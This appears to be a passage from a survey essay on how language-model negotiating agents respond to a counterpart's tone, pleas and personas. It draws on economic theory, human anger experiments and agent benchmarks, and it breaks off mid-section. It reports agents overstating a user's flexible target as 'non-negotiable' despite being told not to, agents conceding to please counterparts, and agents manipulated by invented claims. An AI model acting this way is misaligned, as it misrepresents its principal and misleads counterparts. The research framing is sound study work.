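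Microsoft Research's later *SocialReasoning-Bench* doesn't settle the question. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash bargained on behalf of buyers against ordinary or manipulative sellers. The models captured almost none of the surplus even from ordinary sellers, so manipulative sellers had little more to gain. The project page lists authority appeals, social proof and loss aversion among the agents' weaknesses but gives no figures for them. The benchmark's documentation, *Generating data*, groups attacks by goal, such as extracting secrets or getting a better price, rather than by the kind of pressure.

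In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues had AI agents negotiate over coffee beans that cost the seller $4 each. Sellers resisted familiar pressure, including appeals to authority, but sometimes sold at a loss when the buyer gave a bizarre reason for a low price, such as an international coffee treaty or a payment algorithm that couldn't go above $3. GPT-5 sold at a loss in 0.5% of these negotiations, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2% and Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. In 1,000 negotiations against a copy of itself that used no such strategy, GPT-5 never sold at a loss.

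Huang and colleagues didn't fix the buyer's offers, so the strategies could have lowered the bids as well as changed the wording. They also counted only sales below cost, which leaves out any seller that was talked down from $7 to $5. The strange reasons are also factual claims, not just wording. But even a seller that believed them had no reason to accept, because it would do better to keep a bean that costs $4 than to sell it to a buyer who can't pay more than $3.

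## When a counterpart's style is evidence of its stakes

A seller can be right to lower its price for a pleading buyer. If buyers who can't pay much plead more often than buyers who can, a plea is evidence of a low reservation price, and a seller that ignores it will lose some sales. But the evidence weakens as more buyers who could pay the full price have their agents plead too.

### How much a plea should change a seller's price

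Suppose a seller with a cost of 40 ZUP can make one final offer. The buyer's limit is either 48 (a "poor" buyer) or 60 (a "rich" one), and the seller can't see which. 30% of buyers are poor. Before anyone assigns personas, 60% of poor buyers plead, compared with 10% of rich ones.

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a pleading buyer is poor. It divides the share of all buyers who are poor and plead by the share of all buyers who plead:

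(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18 ÷ 0.25 = 0.72

If the seller asks for 48, both rich and poor buyers accept and the seller gains 8. If it asks for 60, only a rich buyer accepts. A pleading buyer has a 28% chance of being rich, so asking it for 60 gains an average of 0.28 × 20 = 5.6, and the seller should ask for 48 instead. A buyer that doesn't plead has only a 16% chance of being poor, so the seller should ask it for 60.

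Now suppose half of the rich buyers who weren't pleading give their agents a pleading persona, because they hope to pay 48. Out of 1,000 buyers:

| | Before the personas | After the personas |
|---|---|---|
| Poor buyers who plead | 180 | 180 |
| Rich buyers who plead | 70 | 385 |
| Chance that a pleading buyer is poor | 72% | 32% |
| Seller's gain from asking 48 | 8 | 8 |
| Seller's average gain from asking 60 | 5.6 | 13.6 |

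The pleas are the same as before, but the seller's best asking price is now 60. A seller that still uses the old 72% will ask for 48 and lose about 5.6 ZUP per pleading buyer.

If *q* is the chance that the buyer is poor, asking for 48 is better when 8 is more than 20 × (1 − *q*), or when *q* is above 0.6. For any cost *c*, low limit *L* and high limit *H*, the threshold is (*H* − *L*) ÷ (*H* − *c*). In this market, a plea pushes *q* over 0.6 if it is more than 3.5 times as common among poor buyers as among rich ones, and it starts out six times as common. The seller should stop lowering its price in response to pleas once 17% of rich buyers plead, which happens if only 8% of the rich buyers who weren't already pleading start to do so.

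The seller also has much more to lose than to gain from believing pleas. If it ignores style and always asks for 60, it earns an average of 14.0 ZUP per buyer, counting failed sales as zero. Responding to pleas raises this to 14.6 before the personas arrive. If the seller keeps responding the same way afterwards, it earns 10.8.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains when such messages can be believed, using the example of Sally, who is applying to a company with a demanding job and an easy one. If Sally would enjoy only the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie and the company can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, so the company learns nothing from her claim.

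A plea over price is like the second version of Sally's application, because every buyer wants the seller to think it is poor. If the seller asked pleading buyers for 48 and everyone else for 60, every rich buyer could save 12 by pleading. At least 70% of the pleading buyers would then be rich, and the seller would do better to ask them for 60 as well. So the discount can't last if buyers plead whenever it lowers their price and sellers notice that they do. Farrell and Rabin call the result a babbling equilibrium, in which the listener ignores the talk and the speaker may as well say anything.

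Cheap talk can be informative even when the speaker has some incentive to exaggerate. In a model that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, the speaker wants the listener to believe a figure only somewhat higher than the truth. Suppose Sally's ability lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and she would like the company to overestimate it by 0.1. She can't credibly give an exact figure, because she would add a bit. But she can credibly say "low" if her ability is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above. The company then estimates 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. If her true ability is 0.25, she would like the company to believe 0.35, and 0.15 is closer to that than 0.65, so she tells the truth. This works only because she doesn't want to exaggerate too much, whereas a buyer that wants the lowest possible price has no such limit.

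Costly signals solve the problem differently. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, education can reveal ability even if it teaches nothing, because less able people find it harder to get. The signal has to be harder to send for the people who would use it to mislead, not just hard for everyone.

Delay can be a costly signal in bargaining. *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* (Cramton, 1992) analyses a model where both sides reveal the strength of their positions by how long they wait before making an offer. A bargainer that expects a large gain loses more by waiting, so it concedes sooner. For example, suppose a buyer can pay 54 now or 46 after a wait. A rich buyer who values the item at 60 would gain 6 now or 14 later, so it pays 54 if waiting would destroy more than 57% of the later gain. A poor buyer can't pay 54, so it waits. The seller can therefore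 learn more about the buyer's position from the wait than from a plea.

A pleading persona is much closer to cheap talk. A principal can create one by adding a sentence or two to the agent's instructions, which is equally easy whether the principal's limit is 48 or 60.

### When free words can still be informative

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, found that talk before serious bargaining can be credible if it affects whether the two sides bargain at all. A buyer that admits it is keen weakens its position but makes the seller more likely to keep negotiating.

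Suppose a seller negotiates with every buyer that says it is keen, and sells to it at 52. The seller negotiates with only a third of the buyers that say they aren't keen, and sells to those at 46. A rich buyer that would pay up to 60 gains 8 by saying it is keen, but only about 4.7 on average by denying it. A poor buyer can't pay 52, so it does better to say it isn't keen. Both kinds of buyer therefore tell the truth, even though lying carries no penalty in itself.

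Something similar seems to happen on eBay. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, studied millions of negotiations and found that items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8% to 12% lower but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. Any seller can type a round number as easily as a precise one, but buyers seem to take it as a sign that the seller is willing to come down. A seller in a hurry may accept lower offers for a better chance of selling, while a patient seller would rather wait for a higher offer.

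A plea is informative in this way only if it puts the deal at risk. A seller with one item and several interested buyers might drop the one that says it has no money, which gives rich buyers a reason not to plead. A seller's agent that can easily talk to every buyer has less reason to drop anyone, so rich buyers can plead with less risk.

People are also more honest than the bargainers in these models. Farrell and Rabin cite an experiment in which people who could talk before bargaining captured more of the available gains than self-interested bargainers could in theory. They take this as a sign that some people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them. If so, a human buyer's plea can be informative simply because many people dislike faking one.

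### What people infer from an angry opponent

The best evidence that people treat a counterpart's emotion as information about the counterpart's limits comes from the three experiments in *The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations*, which van Kleef (2004) describes in full in *Emotion in social conflict*. In the first, 128 students in Amsterdam played sellers of mobile phones and negotiated over price, warranty and service. They thought the buyer was another student, but it was a program that made a fixed series of offers. A seller could earn up to 760 points.

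After some rounds, the sellers saw a note about what the buyer planned to offer next. The planned offer was always the same, but for some sellers the note began with an angry sentence, such as "this offer makes me really angry", and for others with a happy one. Over six rounds, sellers lowered their demands by 210 points for an angry buyer, 173 for one that showed no emotion and 122 for a happy one.

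The sellers facing an angry buyer became angrier but still conceded more, so catching the buyer's mood is unlikely to explain their concessions.

In the second experiment, van Kleef asked 103 students to estimate the worst terms the buyer would accept. On a scale from 1 to 15, where higher numbers meant a more demanding buyer, they put angry buyers at 8.27 and happy ones at 7.29. The program also varied how much the buyer conceded:

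| Size of buyer's concessions | Seller's concession to an angry buyer | Seller's concession to a happy buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 240 | 73 |
| Moderate | 219 | 146 |
| Large | 208 | 166 |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance. Sellers seem to have relied on emotion mainly when the buyer's offers gave them little hope of a good deal.

When the buyer made small concessions, the sellers' estimates of its limits accounted for about 40% of the effect of the buyer's emotion on how much they conceded. The rest must have come from something else, such as a wish to calm the buyer down. The 40% figure is a correlation, because the researchers didn't vary the sellers' estimates directly.

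Anger also works partly as a threat. In *Hot or cold*, Sinaceur, Van Kleef and colleagues compared angry messages with explicit threats from a simulated opponent and found that the threats drew larger concessions. A threat states what will happen if the other side doesn't concede, which anger only implies.

Whether people concede to anger also depends on whether they find it acceptable. *Cultural Reactions to Anger Expression can Affect Negotiation Outcomes*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes experiments in which Asian and Asian American participants conceded less to an angry opponent than to an unemotional one. They conceded more to the angry opponent if told by the researchers that showing anger was acceptable in the study. European Americans became less willing to concede when told it was unacceptable.

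### Why alternatives matter

Sinaceur and Tiedens (2006), in *Get mad and get more than even*, found that anger gained concessions only from people with poor alternatives. Jarrett (2006), in *Why you should add a bit of Grrrrr to your negotiations…*, describes their two studies. In one, 157 students imagined selling for a technology company and read about a negotiation with a buyer. They conceded more if the buyer got angry, but only if they had been told that their business was struggling. In the other, 142 students negotiated in pairs as employers and job candidates. Employers coached to look angry, for instance by frowning or banging the table, got better terms than employers told to hide their emotions, but only from candidates who thought there were no other jobs.

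The earlier price example shows why this can be sensible. If the seller has another offer of 47, selling at 48 gains it only 1 more ZUP. The probability that the buyer is poor must then exceed 92% (12 ÷ 13), rather than 60%, to justify lowering the price, so a plea that brings the seller's estimate to 72% is no longer enough. Two sellers can draw the same conclusion from a buyer's manner and still set different prices, because one has more to lose if the buyer walks away.

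### When people fake it

In van Kleef's first two experiments, the sellers believed the buyer didn't know they could see its notes, so they had no reason to suspect it was faking its emotions. A third experiment, with 77 students, separated the buyer's private feelings from the emotions it chose to show. The sellers saw the private notes as before, but also received angry or happy messages that the buyer had supposedly sent on purpose. The table shows the sellers' average demands in points, so lower numbers are better for the buyer.

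| Messages the buyer sent | Buyer privately angry | Buyer privately happy |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 465 | 541 |
| Angry | 532 | 522 |

A buyer that was privately happy gained only 19 points by sending angry messages instead of happy ones. A buyer that was privately angry but sent happy messages gained 76. The sellers may have dismissed the happy buyer's anger as a tactic, but that doesn't explain why a buyer that was privately angry did worse when it sent angry messages than when it hid its anger. Van Kleef thinks the angry messages frightened sellers and distracted them from the private notes, and the sellers who received those messages did report more fear.

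An agent's style resembles the messages much more than the notes. The counterpart sees only text the agent chose to send, so the large effects in the first two experiments may not carry over to personas, even if the counterpart reasons as people do.

Faked anger can also backfire. *The consequences of faking anger in negotiations* (Côté, Hideg and Van Kleef, 2013) compared surface acting, where people show anger they don't feel, with deep acting, where they make themselves feel it. In one of the two experiments, described in Pacific Standard's *Anger is a Valuable Negotiation Tool*, 140 students watched a 90-second video of a man offering $2,400 for a used car listed at $3,500. The actor showed no emotion in one version, faked anger with glaring eyes and a clenched jaw in another, and recalled something that had really made him angry for the third.

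The students asked for the lowest price after seeing real anger and the highest after seeing fake anger. The real anger made the buyer seem tougher, while the fake anger made the students trust him less. In a face-to-face experiment by Côté and colleagues, faking anger also raised the other side's demands by lowering trust.

These results seem to conflict with those of the coached employers, who profited from acting angry. The candidates' lack of other jobs may explain part of the difference. Some employers may also have become angry for real, since earlier research that Jarrett mentions suggests that expressing an emotion can make people feel it. The pretence in the video was also obvious, so the experiment shows that anger backfires when people can tell it is fake, but not how well a convincing fake would work.

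### Whether the same things restrain an agent

The effort of faking a style limits people much more than it limits agents. The actor had to recall an infuriating memory, and few people could do that for every purchase. A persona takes only a line or two of instructions, and the principal can reuse it in thousands of negotiations. Some people stay honest because they dislike faking, but that dislike also matters less when the principal only has to write an instruction.

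However, a persona can hurt the buyer who uses it if it makes deals fail. Suppose calm buyers always get a deal at 46, while angry buyers pay 44 but lose a fifth of their deals. A poor buyer with a limit of 48 gains 2 by staying calm and an average of 3.2 by acting angry. A rich buyer with a limit of 60 gains 14 by staying calm and an average of 12.8 by acting angry, because it loses more each time a deal fails. If principals know these odds and choose accordingly, only poor buyers will use the angry persona, and anger will be good evidence of a low limit even though no buyer feels angry. A pleading persona that doesn't reduce the deal rate lacks this drawback, so by this reasoning it should be weaker evidence of a low limit than an angry one.

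Faked emotion is also harder to detect in agents. *When expressions of fake emotions elicit negative reactions* (Hideg and van Kleef, 2017) reports that research shows people can reliably spot inauthentic displays of emotion. But a typed plea has no facial or vocal cues. An agent for a buyer that really is poor and an agent with a pleading persona can send exactly the same words, in which case their tone would not distinguish them.

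A seller can still check what a buyer says against what it offers. The buyer in Long and colleagues' car negotiation offered more than it had said it could pay. An offer like that is better evidence of the buyer's limit than its plea.

A seller that deals with many buyers can also track how often they plead. In the invented market, 25% of buyers plead before the personas arrive and 56.5% afterwards. If the seller knows that 18% of all buyers are poor and plead, it can estimate the chance that a pleading buyer is poor, without knowing which pleas are false, by dividing 18% by the share of buyers now pleading. Once more than 30% of buyers plead, the estimate falls below 0.6 and the seller should ask everyone for 60. This protects the seller but not the poor buyers, who can no longer get a deal.

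Reputation restrains people because they often have to deal with each other again. *Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation* reports four studies in which faking anger brought little immediate benefit, made the other side genuinely angry, and damaged trust in ways that carried over into later dealings. In *Tactical anger in negotiation*, Jang and Bottom (2022) had pairs negotiate live and found that anger generally reduced trust and made the deal harder to carry out.

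This restraint depends on the counterpart remembering who it dealt with. A shopper whose agent buys one used car from a stranger has little reputation to protect. If the seller's agent starts each negotiation without a record of earlier ones, the shopper could send the same agent back the next day with a different persona. A company that negotiates with the same suppliers every month has more reason to protect its reputation, because the suppliers can keep records and compare its agent's pleas with what the company later proved able to pay.

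## What models infer from a counterpart's style

In the game that Jeon and colleagues print, the cutthroat buyer first noted in its private reasoning that the seller's pleading "seems like a negotiation tactic". Later, when the seller was writing as if in tears, the buyer paid 50 ZUP because "their emotional state suggests this is truly their bottom line", although the seller's actual minimum was 40.

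The plea may have misled the buyer, but the buyer gave three reasons for accepting: the price was comfortable, the seller might walk away, and the buyer had only one proposal left. The seller had also said it could go no lower, which is a factual claim in any tone. The buyer had 10 ZUP to lose, so accepting would have been reasonable even if it had known the seller's cost.

The seller seems to have made a similar mistake. Its reasoning describes the buyer's threat to go to another seller as credible, although the game has only one seller.

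Reasoning of this kind doesn't establish why the buyer accepted. A model can write down a reason that had no effect on its choice.

### Misjudging the stakes or simply giving way

If a model does concede more to a pleading counterpart, it may have misread the plea as evidence that the other side has little room left to concede, and lowered its own demands to save the deal.

A model may also give way without changing its beliefs, because its training made it agreeable. Developers train most chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and raters tend to favour answers that sound agreeable. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, suggest but did not test that this could lead an agent to concede too early or accept the other side's framing, even if it reasons well.

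Better information should help a model that concedes because it misjudges the stakes, but it won't help one that would concede anyway.

Asking for the model's estimate of the other side's limit would help to separate the explanations. Suppose a program plays the seller, asks for 52 ZUP and attaches either a calm message or a plea. A researcher then gives the conversation so far to two copies of the buyer's model. One copy makes the next offer. The other only estimates the lowest price the seller would take. (With a single copy, the question itself might change the offer.) These invented numbers show what each explanation predicts:

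| Explanation | Estimate after calm message | Estimate after plea | Offer after calm message | Offer after plea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudged stakes | 42 | 47 | 45 | 48 |
| Agreeableness | 42 | 42 | 45 | 48 |
| Changed belief that doesn't affect the offer | 42 | 47 | 45 | 45 |
| No response to the plea | 42 | 42 | 45 | 45 |

Even if the buyer's estimate and offer both change, the new estimate might not have caused the new offer. The researcher can check by repeating the test after telling the buyer that the seller's cost is 40. A buyer that had only misjudged the stakes should now make the same offer to both sellers, while an agreeable one should still offer more to the pleading seller. Thanks and compliments would be another useful comparison, because they reveal little about a seller's limit. If the buyer concedes as much in response to them as to a plea, misjudgement is an unlikely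 reason.

Both processes could operate at once, as they seem to in people. The sellers van Kleef studied estimated the buyer's limits, but those estimates explained only part of their response to the buyer's emotion. When Yang and colleagues pressed models to accept an answer, adding an emotional sentence made the models slightly less likely to give in, which counts against the simplest version of the agreeableness explanation.

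### What tone reveals in TERMS-Bench

TERMS-Bench, which uses a programmed counterpart, comes close to this test. Zhang and colleagues gave each counterpart a hidden type, made up of a reservation price, a level of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance.

Conciliatory counterparts tend to write positive messages and aggressive ones negative messages, with some random variation. The program also gives each message a posture (conceding, holding or pressing), which depends on the counterpart's stance, how much it has just conceded and how close the deadline is. Neither the counterpart's reservation price nor its urgency directly affects the tone, so a buyer would be wrong to take a warm message as a sign that the seller is near its limit, or a pressing one as a sign that the seller is in a hurry.

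Tone is still useful evidence of how the counterpart will bargain. In the benchmark's main conditions, holding firm makes a conciliatory counterpart more likely to accept an offer and an aggressive one less likely. A negotiator therefore profits from holding out for more when the counterpart is conciliatory.

Although the cues were truthful, all 13 models captured less of the surplus when they received them. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that pressing messages made the models' bargaining brittle and warm messages led them to concede too much, which would be almost exactly the wrong response to warmth.

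In each round, the models also had to report their beliefs about the counterpart's type. For every leading model, the combined error stayed flat or grew over ten rounds, even though each round brought new prices and messages. Stance contributed the most error, although tone reveals it more directly than any other part of the type.

More accurate beliefs didn't reliably lead to better deals. Grok 4.20 had the lowest average error (0.212) and captured 60% of the surplus, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest (0.271) and captured 64%.

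### Giving a model the right beliefs

Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens when a model doesn't have to work out the counterpart's type for itself. They compared each model with a reference strategy that makes close to the best possible use of the evidence under the program's rules. In one version, the model received the correct probabilities for the hidden type, calculated from the negotiation so far. In another, it received the true type, including the reservation price. The table shows how much of each model's shortfall from the reference strategy this recovered:

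| Model | Recovered with correct probabilities | Further recovery with the true type | Remaining shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | about 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

The −31% means that Claude Opus 4.7 did better than the reference strategy when the model was given the counterpart's true type, because the reference strategy has to work from probabilities.

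Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the correct probabilities closed almost none of the gap, so misreading the evidence was probably not the main reason it fell short. A strong habit of giving way also seems unlikely, because it bargained very well when it knew the counterpart's limit for certain. GPT-4o-mini gained little even when it knew the limit. Agreeableness is unlikely to explain this, since the model reached agreement in only 52% of the negotiations where a deal was possible.

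These figures describe the whole shortfall, and tone causes only a small part of it. A more direct test would keep the counterparts' pricing rules the same and compare the beliefs models report with the cues muted and unmuted. If the models' estimates of the reservation price matched but their offers differed, misjudging that price could not explain the loss.

### Accurate beliefs that don't guide the offers

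A model can also know what its counterpart wants without bargaining any better. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B-A22B negotiate a car sale, then repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. The agents had to settle ten terms, including price, car model, delivery date and warranty. In some negotiations, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities.

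The lists worked as intended. Another model read the agents' written reasoning and checked their stated beliefs about the other side's priorities. By the middle of the negotiation, more than 70% of these beliefs were correct for buyers with a list. Agents without a list also did better than chance.

The table gives the Qwen results on a scale where 0 is as good as walking away and 1 is the agent's ideal deal. In the last two columns, failed negotiations are scored as zero.

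| Who had the list | No deal | Buyer, completed deals | Seller, completed deals | Buyer, all negotiations | Seller, all negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13% | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Buyer | 12% | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Seller | 22% | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Both | 14% | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.36 |

When only the seller had the list, completed deals were better for the buyer and slightly worse for the seller, though the seller's loss per deal could be due to chance. More negotiations also failed. If failed negotiations are counted as zero, the buyer's advantage disappears and the seller's loss grows. There is no sign that the seller benefited from knowing what the buyer wanted.

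The seller seems to have used the list to please the buyer. Sellers tended to move their offers towards what they believed the buyer wanted, without getting much in return. When a seller gave up its preferred car model or interior, the final price differed by less than $1,000 from the price when the buyer gave way. This fits the agreeableness explanation. But buyers, played by the same model, tended to move away from what they believed the seller wanted, so the model wasn't equally agreeable in both roles. It may have learned to please customers in particular, although Cosentino and colleagues didn't test this.

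Opening offers mattered more, as Ríos and colleagues also found. Across 123 deals for a sedan, the final price followed the first price either agent proposed and had little to do with how much the buyer or seller cared about price.

The informed agents got their beliefs from a list in their instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how well models read style. These agents stated accurate beliefs about their counterparts, but the beliefs did little to improve their offers, which is a reason to be cautious about written reasoning.

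### Trusting messages and tough offers

Some early models lost money by accepting the other side's false claims. *Negotiating with LLMS* (2023) describes people bargaining with a model over a used car. The model often accepted false accusations that it had made a mistake, and it could drop well below its real minimum if a buyer invented a context, such as a country where the car was worthless. The invented context misled the model about the value of its own car, and its estimate of what the buyer could pay didn't have to change.

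In newer models, credulity and losses are less closely linked. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), agents traded cheap groceries such as rice and soap. For up to six rounds, both agents simultaneously named a price and sent a message. They traded at the midpoint once the buyer's price met or exceeded the seller's. In the conditions below, one agent knew both reservation prices, while the other knew only its own and the range of its counterpart's.

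GPT-5.2 then rated how readily the uninformed agent believed claims it couldn't check, on a scale from 0 (complete distrust) to 4 (complete trust), with 2 as neutral.

| Model | Uninformed buyer's credulity | Uninformed buyer's share of the surplus | Uninformed seller's credulity | Uninformed seller's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.58 | 70% | 2.59 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.28 | 69% | 2.61 | 64% |
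| GPT-5.2 | 2.25 | 66% | 2.35 | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.31 | 59% | 2.51 | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.48 | 58% | 2.69 | 64% |

The uninformed agents were slightly too trusting by this measure, and the informed agents regularly misled them. One seller with a reservation price of $1.29 presented $1.95 as fair. Yet the uninformed agents got the larger share with every model and in both roles. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that informed agents conceded towards their counterparts' ambitious offers. An agent that knows both limits may aim for an even split, while one that knows only a range may ask for much more at the start.

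Training a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to earn more as a buyer produced a similar mismatch. When neither side knew the other's limit, the trained buyer's credulity rating rose by about 0.11, but its share of the surplus also rose, by 10 to 14 percentage points.

The claims in these negotiations were mostly about prices and costs, and no agent had an emotional persona. Still, the results show why a trusting reply to a plea doesn't prove that an agent is susceptible to it, since the agent can write "I understand how hard this is for you" without changing its offer.

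### When a buyer's conduct reveals its limit

It would also be a mistake to consider only the offers, because an agent can accidentally reveal its principal's stakes. In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), buyer agents shopped for headphones on behalf of six kinds of consumer, from a graduate student to a serious audiophile. These agents received a description of the consumer but not the consumer's spending limit, which the researchers set between $50 and $500. Other buyer agents received only a budget and an order to keep it secret.

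After each conversation, a separate model read the transcript and estimated the most the buyer would pay. The table shows how much this estimate rose, on average, for each extra dollar in the buyer's assigned limit. A value of 1 means that the estimate rose by a full dollar, and 0 means that it didn't change.

| Buyer's instructions | Transcript | Rise in estimate per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|
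| Description of the consumer | Complete | $1.00 |
| Description of the consumer | Personal details removed | $0.93 |
| Description without financial words | Complete | $0.85 |
| Secret budget | Complete | $0.21 |

Most of the information seems to have come from how the agents shopped. The student's agent questioned whether a better pair was worth another $40. The audiophile's agent asked about technical specifications and didn't object to a price of $399.99. These signals remained after the researchers removed occupations, hobbies and other personal details, although some remarks about wanting a "reasonable price" also stayed in. Questions and reactions to prices are more a matter of conduct than tone, but a seller could still learn from them.

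The seller in the conversation didn't make these estimates or use them to set a price. Claude Haiku 4.5 played every part and also made the estimates, so another model might estimate the buyers' limits less accurately. The researchers set those limits by judging what each kind of consumer would pay. The experiment therefore shows that Claude linked the descriptions to roughly the same prices as the researchers did.

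Nobody in this experiment was trying to look poor. If well-paid consultants started giving their agents a student's description, that description would become weaker evidence of being poor, as with the pleas in the earlier Bayesian example.

### Firm claims that nobody asked for

An agent's style can also mislead a counterpart about the stakes even when its principal doesn't want to bluff. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that received all their instructions in advance with agents that could consult a user during the negotiation. The study covered 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models, with GPT-5.6 Terra playing the user.

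Agents described a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17.35% of negotiations with a user present, compared with 2.92% without one. One user called its preference "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and warned the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the counterpart that the target was "non-negotiable".

None of these agents had a tough persona, and Pan and colleagues don't know why a user's presence had this effect. The false limits also brought little benefit. Their correlation with an agent's earnings was 0.08, compared with 0.39 for how ambitious its opening offer was.

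The counterpart can't see whether an agent is consulting a user, so it can't tell when to discount the agent's claim that a term is non-negotiable. If it mistakes a target for a fixed limit, it may concede too much or walk away from a deal that both principals would have accepted. A counterpart that knew roughly how often agents overstate their limits would treat "non-negotiable" as weak evidence and test it with another offer.

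### Keeping tone away from the decision

If a counterpart's tone misleads a model or makes it concede, one remedy is to have one component choose the offers and another put them into words. Zhang and colleagues trace this kind of design to *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018), by He, Chen and colleagues. To protect against pleas, the component that chooses the offers must also be unable to read the counterpart's messages. In the strictest version, it sees only the two sides' offers and the number of rounds left.

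An offer-only component makes the agent immune to begging, but it also discards every reason and condition in the messages. For example, it would miss a seller's statement that it can accept 48 if the buyer collects the item today, or a receipt that proves the seller's cost. The loss is greater in contracts with several terms, where an agent needs to learn which ones matter most to the other side.

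Simple rules that respond only to offers have had mixed results. Liu's rule-based agent did far better than any language model in the same test. In TERMS-Bench, a rule that moved 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer captured 39%, which was less than 12 of the 13 models captured. A principal that switches to a rule therefore needs one that suits its counterparts.

Another remedy is to turn each incoming message into a standard form before the bargaining model sees it. A program or a second model fills in the form, and the rest of the text goes no further. The designer has to choose which fields to include. Applied to the pleading seller's last message, three possible forms would give the buyer's agent this:

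| Fields on the form | What the buyer's agent sees |
|---|---|
| Price | Offer: 50 |
| Price and claimed limit | Offer: 50. Claimed minimum: 50 |
| Price, claimed limit and reasons | Offer: 50. Claimed minimum: 50. Reason: would default on loans |

All three forms remove the tears, but only the shortest also removes the false minimum, and it would remove a true one too. The longer forms keep information that could save a deal, but they also repeat invented facts in a neutral tone, which might make those facts more convincing.

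Albayaydh and Zhao propose a structured format with separate message types for offers, counteroffers, acceptances, rejections and disclosures, and a program that checks each message before delivery. In tests with two models, agents using a structured format always reached agreement, compared with about 97% and 93% of the time in free conversation. With only 30 trials per condition, the difference is one or two negotiations per model. The researchers didn't vary the counterpart's tone, so the result doesn't show whether the format makes models less susceptible to it.

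The muted messages in TERMS-Bench are better evidence for a filter. They removed a truthful clue to the counterpart's stance, yet the models did better. A more skilled negotiator could use that clue to hold firm against conciliatory counterparts, so the same filter would cost it money. Sellers might also lose the kind of information that Alavi and Nozari found in buyers' questions and reactions to prices.

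Giving agents a reference price may reduce the problem without hiding anything. Zhang and colleagues reran TERMS-Bench with real Amazon products and gave the agents product information and market prices. The loss from informative tone shrank for all 11 models they compared, by a median of 4 percentage points. No model had lost more than about 6 points in the original version, so at least half now lost no more than about 2. But the bargaining range was also much narrower relative to the possible prices, which may explain part of the improvement.

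Prompting the model for more structured reasoning has been less successful. Cosentino and colleagues required agents to name a concession and a demand to make in return before each offer. Among informed agents, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%, and the completed deals were no more efficient. A general instruction to distrust appeals can also worsen results, as it did when Liu tested Li and Shi's prompt.

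## What principals gain by setting their agent's manner

Adding a line about manner to an agent's instructions takes a principal almost no effort, so even a small gain would make it worthwhile. In most of the experiments so far, researchers wrote the personas. When people wrote instructions for their own agents, the results depended heavily on who wrote them, but asking for aggressive bargaining made no clear difference to prices. Principals also have to choose without seeing each other's instructions. If each chooses the manner that serves its own interests best, both can end up worse off than with agents given no instructions about manner.

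### How much depends on the writer

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), the economists Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents haggling over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal left a surplus of $4,000 to divide. Each person wrote instructions for one buyer and one seller, and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting them. The agents then bargained with other participants' agents. Participants received a bonus equal to the average surplus their agents won across the two roles, divided by 1,000, so someone whose agents always split the surplus evenly earned $2.

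Everyone had the same car, alternatives and goal, so differences in the results couldn't come from some people wanting the car more than others. They could come from the instructions people wrote, or from chance, since a model can bargain differently each time it gets the same instructions.

Personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation in results, and a numerical summary of the instructions' text explained 63%. Gender and personality were among the characteristics that predicted how well people did, sometimes in the opposite direction from negotiations between humans. The agents had no information about these characteristics, so the characteristics can only have affected results through the instructions. *Agentic Interactions* reports that results varied at least as much among agents as among people bargaining for themselves.

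The 63% covers everything in the instructions, including opening offers, limits and when to concede. Participants had to write a "strategic playbook", so manner was probably a small part of what most of them wrote. The experiment is good evidence that some people instruct agents much better than others, a skill Imas and colleagues call machine fluency, but we can't tell from it whether an angry or pleading tone was part of that skill. People's hunches about manner may also be poor. Cold agents tended to do worse in the MIT competition, although many entrants had assumed that a ruthless agent would do best, according to MIT Sloan.

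### Aggressive instructions among colleagues

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents by having them trade real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Each employee had a budget of $100. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and the employees couldn't intervene. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

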